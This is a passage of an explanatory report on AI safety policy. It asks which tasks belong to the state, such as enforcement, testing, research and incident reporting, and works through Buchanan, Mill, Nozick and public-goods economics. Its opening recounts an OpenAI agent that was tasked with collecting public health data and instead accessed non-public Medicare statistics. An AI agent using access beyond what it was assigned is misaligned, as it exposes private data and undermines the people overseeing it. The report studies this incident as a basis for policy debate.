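# Which AI safety tasks belong to the state: enforcing rules against misuse and providing public goods

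## What does it mean for an AI safety task to belong to the state?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether because people use them to commit crimes or because the systems behave in ways nobody intended. Governments make rules and punish those who break them, and they spend public money on research, testing and warnings about new threats. The rule-making has grown quickly. American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers. People disagree about how much of this work only a government can do, and how much it could leave to companies, universities or private inspectors.

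On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) gained access to non-public statistics at Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, discovered the breach in August but told the government only on September 10, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). The agent had been assigned to collect public health data, and OpenAI sent its notice to a low-level public email inbox, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

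According to Head Topics, the OpenAI agent that breached a health system had broken no current law, and the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Some people's first thought had been punishment. "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking," the AI researcher Toby Walsh said in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

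Others wanted the government to spend more. Experts asked for extra money and staff for two young agencies, the AI Safety Institute, which tests models, and the Office of AI, which oversees national standards. The government had tended to favor this approach before the breach. In its National AI Plan, it dropped the mandatory guardrails it had earlier proposed for high-risk AI and put A$30 million into the institute, which could monitor harms and give advice but had no legal powers, as the trade magazine IDM explained in *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*.

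In November the government moved towards compulsory rules, accepting all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and planning a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The recommendations are more tentative than the headlines. They ask the government to consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents and to examine options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Ministers had not given up on prevention. Prosecution comes after the damage when attacks are fast, and the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers now take about ten hours to exploit a newly found software flaw, down from about two and a half years.

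Was Australia short of a law, money for defence, or both? The general question is which AI safety tasks the state should do itself, which it should only fund or authorise, and which others can do without state involvement. Economists argued about versions of this question long before computers existed.

### Smith's three duties and Buchanan's two states

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith gave the sovereign, meaning the government, only three duties. It must defend society against other societies. It must protect each member, as far as possible, from injustice by every other member, which in practice means police and courts. And it must build and maintain certain public works and institutions. Smith limited this last duty to works whose profit could never repay the individuals who built them but which may more than repay society as a whole. Fraser Institute's *The role of government*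 (2022) quotes the passage in full. A bridge that a company could run at a profit would not qualify, nor would one with too little use to justify its cost.

Smith also said that governments have no duty to direct private industry towards the uses that best serve society. He thought no human knowledge could suffice for it. That objection is a problem for anyone who wants officials to steer the development of AI as a whole, but it applies much less to a law against breaking into computers.

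Two centuries later the American economist James Buchanan divided the state along similar lines. In the chapter *Constitutional Contract* of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he starts with people who have no state. They spend effort stealing from one another and guarding against theft, and all could gain by agreeing to stop. But each would gain even more by continuing to steal while the others stopped.

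Buchanan gave a numerical example with two people, A and B. If they respect each other's rights, A gets 19 units of benefit and B gets 7. If neither does, they get 9 and 2. But each can gain by cheating while the other stays honest. If only A cheats, A gets 22 and B gets 1. If only B cheats, B gets 11 and A gets 3. An agreement to respect each other's rights may still hold between two people, because each expects the other to retaliate. In a large population, one person's cheating hardly changes how anyone else behaves, so this restraint disappears, many people cheat, and the agreement collapses unless somebody enforces it.

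Buchanan called the part of the state that enforces rules the protective state. He compared it to a referee whom two boys appoint for a game of marbles. The referee applies the rules, but he does not write them or decide how many marbles each boy starts with. He also does not weigh costs against benefits when he makes a call, because he only has to determine whether a player broke a rule. The productive state is the agency through which the people living under those rules buy goods they will use in common. It works through a legislature, where people weigh costs and benefits to decide which goods to buy, how much of each to buy, and who pays.

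The two functions differ most plainly in their tools. The state protects people by using or threatening force against a particular person, through a fine, a prison term or an order to stop. It supplies shared goods by taxing everyone and spending the proceeds. Taxes are compulsory too. A chapter on public goods in *Patterns of Order*, a set of writings on local government, remarks that paying a tax shows only that someone prefers paying to going to jail. But taxes fall on people who have done nothing wrong, so they need a different justification.

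Protection is justified by people's rights, so a burglary victim has a claim on the courts whether or not the case is worth its cost to the country. Public spending is justified by shared benefit, which means someone has to show that people get more from the good than they give up for it. These justifications set different limits. As Buchanan saw it, enforcement may go no further than the agreed rules, so a judge who rewrites them has overstepped. Spending ought to stop where another dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of benefit, but voters will disagree about where that is.

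Some classical liberals think the state should protect people and do almost nothing else, as in the philosopher Robert Nozick's famous "minimal state". Buchanan accepted that the state should both protect rights and supply public goods, but he worried that a state strong enough for the first or large enough for the second can exceed its limits and violate the rights it exists to secure. He called this the predatory state, as the Fraser Institute's *Ethics and Economics* (2023) recounts. The economist Christopher Coyne applies this concern to protection in particular, arguing in *The Protective State* that even legitimate enforcement centralises power and builds up skills and equipment for coercion.

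The two functions overlap. Buchanan granted that enforcement is itself a public good, since everyone gains from living where rights are secure, including people who contributed nothing. The state therefore has to decide how much to spend on police, just as it does with roads. Because both functions provide public goods, it is better to sort the state's tasks by whether the state compels someone in order to protect others or pays for something everyone can use.

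The picture of the state as a referee is also hard to apply to AI. A referee applies existing rules, and in the Medicare case Australia apparently had none that fitted. Creating a new offence changes the rules of the game, which Buchanan wanted the players to do. For AI policy, it is more useful to define the protective function broadly, as the state's task of preventing and punishing harm that some people do to others, by law and if necessary by force. This includes passing laws as well as enforcing them. The public-goods function is the state's task of securing useful goods that markets undersupply because people can use them without paying.

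On these definitions, the state can prevent harm through either enforcement or public spending. For example, the law might require a company to test a model for safety before release, or a public laboratory might offer the test for free. Only the legal requirement uses force. LawAI treats the choice between acting before a harm and responding after it as a separate question with its own trade-off. Rules set in advance require lawmakers to predict harms, and may restrict too much. Remedies afterwards let the law develop from experience, but victims suffer the harm first, and a slow lawsuit may never compensate them for it.

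### Goods, harms and the people behind a model

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and the supplier cannot easily keep it from people who have not paid. Mosquito control and weather forecasts qualify. Bread does not, however much people need it, because a baker can refuse a customer who will not pay and two people cannot eat the same slice. When nobody can withhold a good, people are tempted to free ride, which means benefiting from it while leaving its cost to others. Once a few people do this without consequence, the rest have a reason to follow, and voluntary contributions gradually stop.

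An externality is a cost or benefit that an action imposes on people who had no part in the decision. *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren 1961, reprinted in *Patterns of Order*) uses the standard example of smoke from a refinery. The managers have little reason to buy equipment that would stop the smoke, because the refinery would pay for it and the neighbours would get the clean air. A company that releases an AI model may be in a similar position if strangers bear part of the risk.

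A developer is the company or group that trains an AI model, as distinct from the businesses that build products on it and the people who use it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut a user off. It loses that control if it releases the model with open weights, which means publishing the model's internal numbers so that anyone can run and alter a copy. LawAI describes this as a dilemma, because open weights can keep power from collecting in a few companies but also make attackers harder to restrain and rules harder to enforce. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold.

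Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. The Medicare breach was not misuse, since by OpenAI's account nobody intended it. Laws have to address faulty models as well as malicious users if they are to cover both that breach and a swindler who writes his letters with a model that works properly.

### Making the rule, paying, doing the work, compelling

The phrase "belongs to the state" covers four separate roles: making the rule, paying for the work, doing it, and compelling unwilling people to comply. A government can take on any one of these roles without the others, and many disputes over whether the state should "do" AI safety are about only one of them.

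Ostrom and colleagues distinguished providing a service at public expense from producing it. They made the distinction as part of a reply to reformers who wanted to merge each American metropolitan area's many cities, counties and special districts into one large government. When a town controls mosquitoes, every resident benefits, and nobody could sell that benefit house by house. But the spray and equipment are ordinary goods, and the town can provide the service while a private firm produces it by spraying under contract.

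According to the later chapter in *Patterns of Order*, the provider still has to raise the money, specify the service, check the producer's performance and hear complaints. The chapter also describes looser arrangements, such as a town that sets the standard for rubbish collection and lets each household hire its own hauler. Something similar is under way in American AI policy, where government makes the demand and private parties do the hiring and checking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

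Contracting out work succeeds only if the agency paying for it can tell good work from bad. Ostrom and his co-authors thought that a measurable target, such as the level of pollutants in air samples, would let a public agency hold an outside producer to account. They conceded that much public work has no such measure. The number of arrests per month, for instance, means little without knowing what the town is like. According to the later chapter, keeping hard-to-measure work inside government does not avoid the problem, because officials who cannot measure a service also have trouble supervising their own employees. Measures of AI safety are still immature, so public laboratories and private contractors both face this problem.

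Who makes and enforces the rules matters as well as who pays for a task and who does it. Ostrom (1972), one of the earlier article's three co-authors, admitted in *Polycentricity* that the article had glossed over rules and their enforcement. Somebody must have the authority to settle and change laws, and somebody must be able to impose sanctions. Ostrom thought this power could be divided among many bodies. In what he called a polycentric system, each body has limited authority to make and enforce rules, and officials are subject to rules as well.

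The table below compares the mosquito contract with two arrangements from AI policy. One is Australia's AI Safety Institute in its original, advisory form. The other is the pair of laws that California and New York passed in 2025. According to LawAI, these laws require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

| Arrangement | Makes the rule | Pays | Does the work | Can compel |
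|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito spraying under contract | The town sets the specification | Taxpayers | A private firm | The town, which can collect the tax |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute, as first planned | Nobody; the institute only advises | Taxpayers | Public employees | Existing regulators, under general laws |
| California and New York frontier laws | State legislatures | Developers | Developers | The states, through civil penalties |

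Australia funded and staffed the institute, but the institute had no power of its own to demand that OpenAI report a breach. California and New York, by contrast, compel developers to act and leave them most of the cost and work. Either arrangement could fairly be described as the state taking responsibility for AI safety.

### Eight tasks

Most of what people now ask of governments on AI safety falls under eight headings:

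- Punishing harmful users: finding and prosecuting people who turn an AI system to crimes such as fraud or computer break-ins.
- Imposing duties on developers: requiring companies to take precautions or disclose risks, with penalties for those that do not.
- Testing models: running evaluations on a particular model, before or after its release.
- Building tests and measurement methods: devising the evaluations themselves and working out what a given score means.
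- Safety research: learning how to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse.
- Collecting incident and threat information: gathering reports of failures and attacks, and warning those who may be next.
- Shared defences: protecting everyone at once, for example by repairing flaws in widely used software before attackers exploit them.
- Licensing inspectors: authorising private bodies to check developers, and withdrawing the authority from those that check badly.

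Several of these use one function of the state to serve the other. With compulsory incident reporting, for example, the state forces a company to disclose information that every other company and agency can use. Australia's plan adds an incentive: companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties.

Legislation also tends to bundle the tasks. Hashim and colleagues describe three American proposals under consideration in December 2026: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and give the government power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before any advanced model's release. But the government could block models without testing them itself. A regulator could act on results from its own staff, a university under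 contract, or an inspector paid by the developer, and it would have different reasons to trust each.

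## How far does the state's duty to protect people reach when the danger comes from AI?

Nozick's minimal state protects rights to life, liberty, property and contract, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains. Someone who uses an AI model to empty a stranger's bank account violates the stranger's property rights just as a forger would, so even a minimal state may pursue him.

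Developers are a harder case because a company that trains a frontier model usually means no harm. Its model may still help a criminal, or do damage nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agent did at Medicare. If the state stops the company before anything has gone wrong, it restricts people who have injured nobody and may never do so. Whether the protective function reaches that far depends on whether exposing people to a risk they have not agreed to can wrong them even if no harm follows.

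### Mill and the sale of poisons

John Stuart Mill took up a similar problem in *On Liberty* (1859) when he asked how far the state may restrict the sale of poisons to prevent murder. He accepted that government should take precautions against crime as well as punish it. But he thought officials could abuse this "preventive function" much more easily than the power to punish, because almost anything people are free to do makes some crime easier. An official who wants to ban something can therefore nearly always say truthfully that it would help someone commit a crime.

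Mill would have banned poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But people also bought it for innocent purposes, and a ban would have affected them too. He rejected a rule that every buyer must have a doctor's certificate, because it would always add expense and sometimes make the poison impossible to get. He accepted compulsory labels, because no buyer could want to be unaware that a substance is poisonous.

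His main proposal was "preappointed evidence", Jeremy Bentham's term for evidence that the law makes people create at the time of a transaction in case of trouble later. The seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity sold, and the purpose the buyer gave. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a witness. These steps would take an honest buyer a few minutes and create a record that could help identify a poisoner.

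A developer that runs a model on its own servers could do much the same by identifying the customers who want its most dangerous capabilities and recording what they do. If the model's weights are open, people can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't keep such a register. A register also works only by deterring people who fear punishment and helping the police after a crime, which is little reassurance if a single crime could kill thousands.

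Mill thought the state could do more than keep records. He would have let only people of good reputation sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, and withdrawn the licence if disorder kept recurring because the keeper tolerated it or could not prevent it. He thought dealers' profit from drunkenness justified restrictions and guarantees that would otherwise infringe liberty. He also accepted in principle that the state could make employers protect workers in dangerous occupations.

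Mill gave more freedom to people who endanger only themselves. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill would warn him and let him choose. A developer that gambles on a dangerous model cannot claim the same freedom, because it endangers other people.

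### Nozick on risky acts

Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), examined risk more closely than Mill had and found it hard to fit into his own theory. He described a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent, then asked why the law should ever prohibit a crossing if the person responsible pays for the damage.

One reason is that offenders often escape. On Nozick's account, crossing a boundary pays on average whenever

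p × (C + D + E) < (1 − p) × G

where p is the chance of capture and G is the gain. C is the compensation owed beyond returning what is left of the loot, D is the distress of arrest and trial, and E is the cost of the investigation and trial. Suppose a thief gains $1,000 and has one chance in ten of being caught. The costs of capture would have to exceed $9,000 to put him off, and compensation will rarely come to that much, so the state has to add a penalty.

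Fear is another reason to prohibit some acts rather than only require compensation for them. If a stranger told you that he might break your arm next month, and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would probably spend the month on edge. If he said the same to many people, nobody would compensate those who worried but were not hurt. Nozick therefore allowed the state to prohibit acts that people fear even when they expect full compensation.

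Many risky acts frighten nobody, and here he looked for a cut-off. Perhaps an act violates your rights once its expected harm to you, meaning the probability of harm multiplied by its size, reaches a certain level. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, which suggests setting the level at a penny. A one-in-a-billion chance of a $10 million loss has an expected cost of exactly one cent, so this rule would forbid a great deal of ordinary life. Nozick could find no principled place to put the line instead. He saw three ways to treat a risky act:

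- Prohibit it, and punish anyone who does it, even if no harm results.
- Permit it, provided that the person compensates anyone actually harmed.
- Permit it, provided that the person compensates everyone exposed to the risk, harmed or not.

It seemed fairest to Nozick to pay everyone exposed to a risk, but working out and making so many payments would cost an enormous amount. Paying only the injured is far cheaper, but the dead cannot collect. Nozick suggested that people could sell a company the right to any payment due on their deaths, and so have the money while alive. This would not work for a catastrophe that left neither the company nor anyone to pay it.

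He also discussed the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death because everybody wants the same freedom. The suggestion fits driving, since most adults both create the danger and face it. It fits frontier AI less well because, although many people benefit from using the models, only a few companies train them, and the risk may fall on people who do neither.

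Nozick was reluctant to forbid all risky acts by people who could not pay for the harm they might cause, because many harmless people would lose their freedom. An epileptic might drive all his life without hitting anyone, and if the state bans him from driving, he has to pay for taxis or a chauffeur. Nozick concluded that the people who become safer must compensate him for this disadvantage. They would owe nothing to a factory owner who had to give up a dangerous process but could run the factory profitably in other ways.

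By this reasoning, the public owes no compensation to a developer that may not release one dangerous model but can still sell its others. A disabled person who loses an AI tool that everyone else may keep using has a stronger claim. Nozick admitted that he had not worked out the details of the principle, and how it applies depends heavily on how one describes an activity. For example, training a frontier model is unusual, but it can also be described as earning a living, which is quite normal.

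Later in the book, Nozick draws his most useful distinction for AI. A country may strike first if its enemy has started the countdown on a weapon, even one that will probably fail, but not merely because a neighbour is growing stronger and might one day decide to attack. He thought the difference was whether the harm still depends on somebody deciding to do wrong. As he first states it, this principle would even protect a person who publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems, since burglars would still have to choose to use them.

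An AI agent that might break into computers is like the weapon, because once it is running no person has to decide anything more. A model useful to fraudsters is more like the alarm plans. Nozick did not say that helping criminals is always permissible, and he left open whether the state may ban acts whose only purpose is to help them. He also held that punishing one person does not reduce another's responsibility. Lawmakers have to settle the question Nozick left open when they choose between penalties for users and duties on developers.

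Other libertarians thought Nozick had conceded far too much. The economist Murray Rothbard, an anarchist, objected that "the sky is the limit" once people may use force against activities they consider risky. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, largely agrees. He is especially troubled that Nozick allows force where the risk is merely unknown, which is a reasonable worry about AI because nobody can measure its largest risks. Warren would allow force only against aggressive actions, such as a robber trying to enter your house, and not against known robbers who are meeting for pizza. He concedes that this test would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. Training a frontier model is more like a dangerous experiment than a burglary, so the test gives little guidance on whether the state may restrict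 it.

### Can a developer pay for the risk of catastrophe?

Nozick thought that companies should face unlimited liability towards outsiders who never chose to deal with them, and expected them to buy insurance. In 2023 Nate Soares, who had spent years on technical AI safety research, applied similar reasoning to human extinction. He argued that even a strict libertarian should want AI developers to pay for the danger they create or stop.

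Soares started with a factory whose lead dust drifts over the neighbours' children. Most libertarians would agree that the owner should pay for the damage. But some people could cause more damage than they can afford to pay for, and the usual solution is insurance. Suppose a hundred people of equal wealth each have a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times what they own. On average, one of them will cause such damage, and the group can pay for it if each person contributes a tenth of their wealth. Soares regards taking such a risk without insurance as a form of theft, because the person who takes it keeps any gains while strangers bear the losses.

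Ordinary insurance fails against a risk that could kill everyone, because an insurer could sell the policy for very little, knowing that nobody would be left to claim. Soares concluded that developers would have to pay, in advance, every person they put at risk. This is Nozick's option of compensating everyone exposed, applied to the whole world. Soares offered it as a principle and did not design a working scheme. Because he doubts that the world could run one, he supports an internationally coordinated halt to AI development, enforced by states.

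His readers found several problems. One was that setting a premium requires estimating the probability of an event that has never happened. One reader tried anyway. He took a forecast that gave a 0.38% chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2100, valued the world at twenty years of its economic output, and spread the bill over 77 years, which came to about $100 billion a year. By the same arithmetic, anyone whose work had a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year, and he was not sure whether that was absurd or fair.

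Another reader pointed out that some people would not accept a substantial risk of death for any sum. If the developer must satisfy everybody, one such person can block the project, however much good it would do. A developer might also offer to pay with a slightly larger share of some future fortune, which would change nothing today. People who dislike an activity can always claim that it harms them, so unless courts can establish which harms are real, a rule about paying for risk would let people interfere with anyone.

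I think these objections damage the insurance scheme more than the complaint behind it. A price that nobody can calculate does not amount to consent. But the complaint also applies to airlines, whose planes fly over people who never agreed to the small chance of a crash. Soares would have airlines pay those people a very small amount. If an airline may fly over someone who refuses the money, somebody else has decided what the risk is worth. In practice that would be a court or a legislature, so his argument depends on a public authority or something very like one.

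### Huemer's case for an intrusive state

The philosopher Michael Huemer had long thought that there were no very strong arguments against libertarianism, but *The Case for Tyranny* (Huemer 2020) describes one that he found hard to answer. If humanity lasts another million years, with eight billion people alive at any time and each living eighty years, then 100 trillion people are still to come. A decision with a one-in-a-million chance of ending the species soon would therefore carry an expected loss of 100 million lives.

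Technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper, and people can use nearly all of it to do harm. Huemer argues that if this continues for long enough, one person will be able to kill everyone at little cost, and that at least one of the world's eight billion people would do it. He does not know what the technology will be, but he gives the example of a cheap device that would let an amateur design a virus.

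Huemer considers three responses. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, but they may not recognise them all in time. People could build defences, but destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. For example, during the Cold War, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that if they built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles. The third response is to watch everyone all the time, especially officials. Huemer left a fourth item blank and asked readers to fill it in. A year later he still called the underlying idea "the strongest argument for a strong state", according to *Mike Huemer on The Case for Tyranny*.

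The argument assumes that attackers will keep their advantage over defenders. They did with missiles, where each interceptor cost more than the missile it was meant to stop. It is less clear that they will with software, where a fix costs almost nothing to copy once written. Restricting particular technologies may also work better than Huemer expects, at least for a while. If only a few companies can afford to train the most dangerous models, the state can monitor those companies and leave everybody else alone. This approach will become less effective as training gets cheaper and model weights spread.

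Watching everyone may not work. Suppose one person in a billion would try to destroy the world, which means eight attempts in a population of eight billion. A system that stopped 99% of attempts would have about a 92% chance of stopping all eight. Over several generations there might be eighty attempts, and the chance of stopping them all would fall to about 45%. Surveillance would have to be nearly perfect for as long as the dangerous technology existed.

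It would also create a new danger. One reader replied that states have been the best means yet devised for destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but said that this doesn't address the threat from a lone attacker. That is true, though the remedy still has to leave people safer overall. Drawing on work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, *Defeatism as Disempowerment* explains that rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers who could refuse to cooperate, and that AI reduces this dependence. People might never be able to remove a government that had both universal surveillance and automated enforcement. Coyne's warning about the protective state would apply especially to such a government.

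Another reader suggested making manufacturers and sellers liable for what their customers do. He predicted that gun dealers would then check buyers very thoroughly. This would put the burden on the people closest to the dangerous product and spare everyone else from constant monitoring. But a company cannot pay for more damage than it is worth, so liability deters least where the possible harm is greatest. Huemer's argument for controlling a few extremely dangerous capabilities is good, but his argument for watching everybody is much weaker.

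### When must the state act?

This report has so far discussed what the state may do. Courts have also had to decide when it must act, and American and European courts have answered differently.

In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that authorities in Wisconsin had not violated a small boy's constitutional rights by failing to protect him from his father's beatings. The authorities knew that Joshua DeShaney was in danger and his mother asked for help many times, according to LSU Law's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Dept. of Soc. Serv*, but they left him with his father, who eventually caused him permanent brain damage. The Due Process Clause forbids the state itself to deprive people of life or liberty without proper procedure, but it does not guarantee them any minimum level of safety. The state does acquire a duty to protect someone when it has limited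 his freedom to act for himself, as it does with a prisoner, Casebriefs' *Deshaney v. Winnebago County Dep’t of Social Services* explains.

The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and his father, killing the father, and the family argued that the police had failed to act on warnings. The court held that the right to life can require the police to protect an identified person if they know or ought to know of a real and immediate risk to that person's life from someone else's crime. They have to take only reasonable steps within their powers. The court found that the British police had not breached this duty.

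An American injured by an AI system would therefore have little chance of convincing a court that the Constitution required the government to regulate the system's developer. Under the *Osman* test, a European might have a claim if the police had seen a man use a chatbot to plan the murder of a named neighbour and had done nothing. The test does not easily cover a small chance that a future model will harm millions of people whom nobody can identify in advance. Legislatures in both places can still create stronger duties by statute. The state has authority to act on most of the risk from AI, but these rulings give individuals no general right to make it do so.

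That authority covers serious risks that people have not accepted, including risks from developers who mean well, but a legislature still has to decide how much risk is too much. Nozick observed that mines and trains can endanger passers-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough chambers in the gun. Society permits the trains because they are useful. Somebody other than Buchanan's referee has to make that judgement, because there is no rule to enforce until a legislature has weighed a model's benefits against its dangers and chosen between a label, a register, a licence and a ban.

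## Which AI safety tasks are public goods?

A legislature that has decided how much risk to accept still has to decide how much safety to buy. In a 1954 article, the economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard rule for how much to buy of things that people share. He later described it as a mathematical version of a theory that went back 75 years, to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers.

People can each buy a different amount of bread, and each stops when another loaf is no longer worth its price. They cannot do this with national defence, an example Samuelson used in 1955 in a passage that Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods* quotes, because everyone in the country gets the same amount. To find what a little more defence is worth, you have to add up what it is worth to every person. A country should therefore keep buying until

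MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where each MB is one person's marginal benefit, meaning the value to that person of a little more of the good, and MC is the marginal cost of supplying it.

Suppose a method for stopping AI agents from breaking into computers would cost $30 million to develop and be worth $10 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $50 million, so the work is worth doing. But no developer will do it alone, because it would spend $30 million to gain $10 million. The table splits the work into three stages and adds a fourth that the developers could also buy.

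| Stage of work | Extra cost | Extra benefit to each developer | Extra benefit to all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| Second | $10 million | $3 million | $15 million |
| Third | $10 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| Fourth | $10 million | $1 million | $5 million |

Under Samuelson's rule, the group should stop after the third stage, where the last $10 million of work yields $10 million of benefit. But no single developer would pay for even the first stage.

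If the five split the cost equally, each would pay $6 million and come out $4 million ahead. If one refuses, the other four can pay $7.5 million each and still come out ahead, while the holdout gets its $10 million benefit without paying. If two refuse, the remaining three only break even, and the project may collapse. So each developer has a reason to hold out as long as it expects the others to go ahead.

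The economist Richard Musgrave gave the first clear account in English of this kind of free riding in a 1939 footnote, according to Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*.

Sometimes one member of the group will pay for everything. If the largest of the five developers stood to gain $35 million from the method, it would pay the $30 million itself, and the other four would benefit for free. The economist Mancur Olson called such a group "privileged" in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and used the idea to explain why private parties supply some public goods without government involvement.

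They may still supply too little, so a public good can be underfunded even when somebody already pays for it. Suppose the large developer's benefit from each stage is three and a half times what the table shows for each of the others. The first two stages are worth $17.5 million and $10.5 million to it, so it buys them. The third stage costs $10 million and would bring the whole group $15 million, but the large developer doesn't buy it because its own benefit would be only $7 million.

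The calculation also counts only the developers. A method that stops AI agents from breaking into hospitals helps patients too, many of them in other countries. Patients are far less able than five companies to organize and share the cost. A government could pay for them, but nobody can observe what the method is worth to each beneficiary. Companies will understate their benefit if they expect to be charged according to it, and exaggerate it if they expect taxpayers to pay.

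### Sorting the eight tasks

A public good passes two tests. One person's use leaves no less for others, and the supplier cannot exclude people who do not pay. Musgrave was the first to combine these tests in a definition, in 1969, as Desmarais-Tremblay explains. A private good such as bread fails both. A subscription television channel passes only the first, since any number of people can watch it but the company can cut off those who stop paying. Economists call this a club good, a category Buchanan analysed in 1965.

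The table applies the tests to the eight AI safety tasks that people ask of governments.

| Task | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the supplier exclude non-payers? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing harmful users | No, so far as punishment deters | No | Public |
| Imposing duties on developers | No | No; a rule also protects strangers | Public |
| Testing models | No, once the results exist | Yes, if the results stay private | Club, or public if published |
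| Building tests and measurement methods | Somewhat; developers can train on published questions and make them useless | Not after publication | Mostly public |
| Safety research | No | Only while it stays secret | Public if published |
| Collecting incident and threat information | No, among defenders | Yes | Club, or public if published |
| Shared defences | No | Sometimes | Public or club |
| Licensing inspectors | No; anyone can consult the list of licence holders | No | Public, though an inspection is a private service |

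These answers classify tasks by what they produce, but the capacity to do the work is usually limited. A detective can investigate only so many frauds at a time, and a laboratory testing one company's model may have to keep another company waiting. For several tasks, the classification also depends on how the results are used. For example, when a government pays for a test, everyone can use the results only if it publishes them.

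AI safety consists of several goods, so it is not a public good as a whole. Published research comes closest to being one. Once a paper explains how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, any developer can use the technique without leaving less of it for others. A small company may still lack the staff or computers to apply it.

Much of the work developers do on their own products is a private good. If a travel agency's chatbot gives customers false advice about cancelling a booking, they complain and go elsewhere. An agency that fixes the problem keeps those customers and can pay for the repair out of the extra sales, so taxpayers have no obvious reason to help. Other safeguards protect people who are not customers. One that stops a model from writing letters for swindlers mainly benefits the people who would have received the letters, and they pay the developer nothing. Public money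 could correct this, but so could a legal duty, which would leave the cost with the developer.

Threat information is usually a club good. A security company can warn a hundred others about a new attack as easily as one, and it can choose whom to warn. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* describes how security companies use trust groups, embargo lists and the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels created in 1999 that show who may know what, and when. The protocol has no legal force. These clubs exclude people to keep warnings from attackers. A warning about an unrepaired flaw is valuable to defenders only until attackers get it, so a government that made the good fully public by publishing every warning immediately would make people less safe.

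### Deterrence as a public good

Economics courses treat law enforcement as a public good, as Buchanan does. The lecture notes *Samuelsons rule for public goods* (2017) list policing and defence alongside street lights, parks and broadcasting. Suppose a gang uses AI to write convincing invoices and sends them to 10,000 small businesses. Prosecuting the gang would cost $500,000 and reduce each business's expected losses by $100, or $1 million in total. The prosecution is worth its cost, but no business would contribute more than $100, and a past victim may contribute nothing if the stolen money can't be recovered.

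Sending the gang to prison also helps protect businesses that did not pay for the investigation, because a would-be swindler who sees it happen does not know which businesses paid. Locks and guards, by contrast, give the owner a private benefit and may leave the neighbours worse off, since a burglar who finds one house well protected may try the next.

Rothbard rejected the idea that protection is a collective want. In the Mises Institute's *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, he remarks that it is the want least likely to be unanimous, since robbers will hardly share it. Samuelson's rule does not require unanimity, because it adds up benefits and costs. But Rothbard's remark exposes a gap in the rule, because someone must first decide whether a robber's lost loot counts as a cost. The usual answer is that it does not, because the robber had no right to it. People therefore have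 to settle who has which rights before they can calculate how much protection to buy.

Rights also limit what the state may do to deter crime. Convicting an innocent person might deter swindlers as much as convicting a guilty one, if the public believed the verdict, and Samuelson's rule does not forbid it. The rule can help set a police budget, but it cannot determine whom the police may arrest.

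### What will developers pay for themselves?

The theory predicts that companies will pay for safety when they can capture the benefit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies this to an industry in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each business over a fee. Each business adds safety training of its own, and the businesses compete for customers. Accidents harm the businesses through lost reputation or penalties, but do not directly harm the provider.

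In the model, a business's cost of serving a customer is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's safety training and k is the business's own, both measured in examples collected. Their effect on safety shrinks as the total grows, at a rate set by β. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general examples fit each business's needs imperfectly. The cost b reflects how expensive unsafe behaviour is, and a is what would remain with perfect training.

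Tsoy found that competition leads these businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry they have only moved from one agency to another. In Tsoy's formulas, the benefit to one business from cutting its own costs exceeds the benefit to the industry by a factor of

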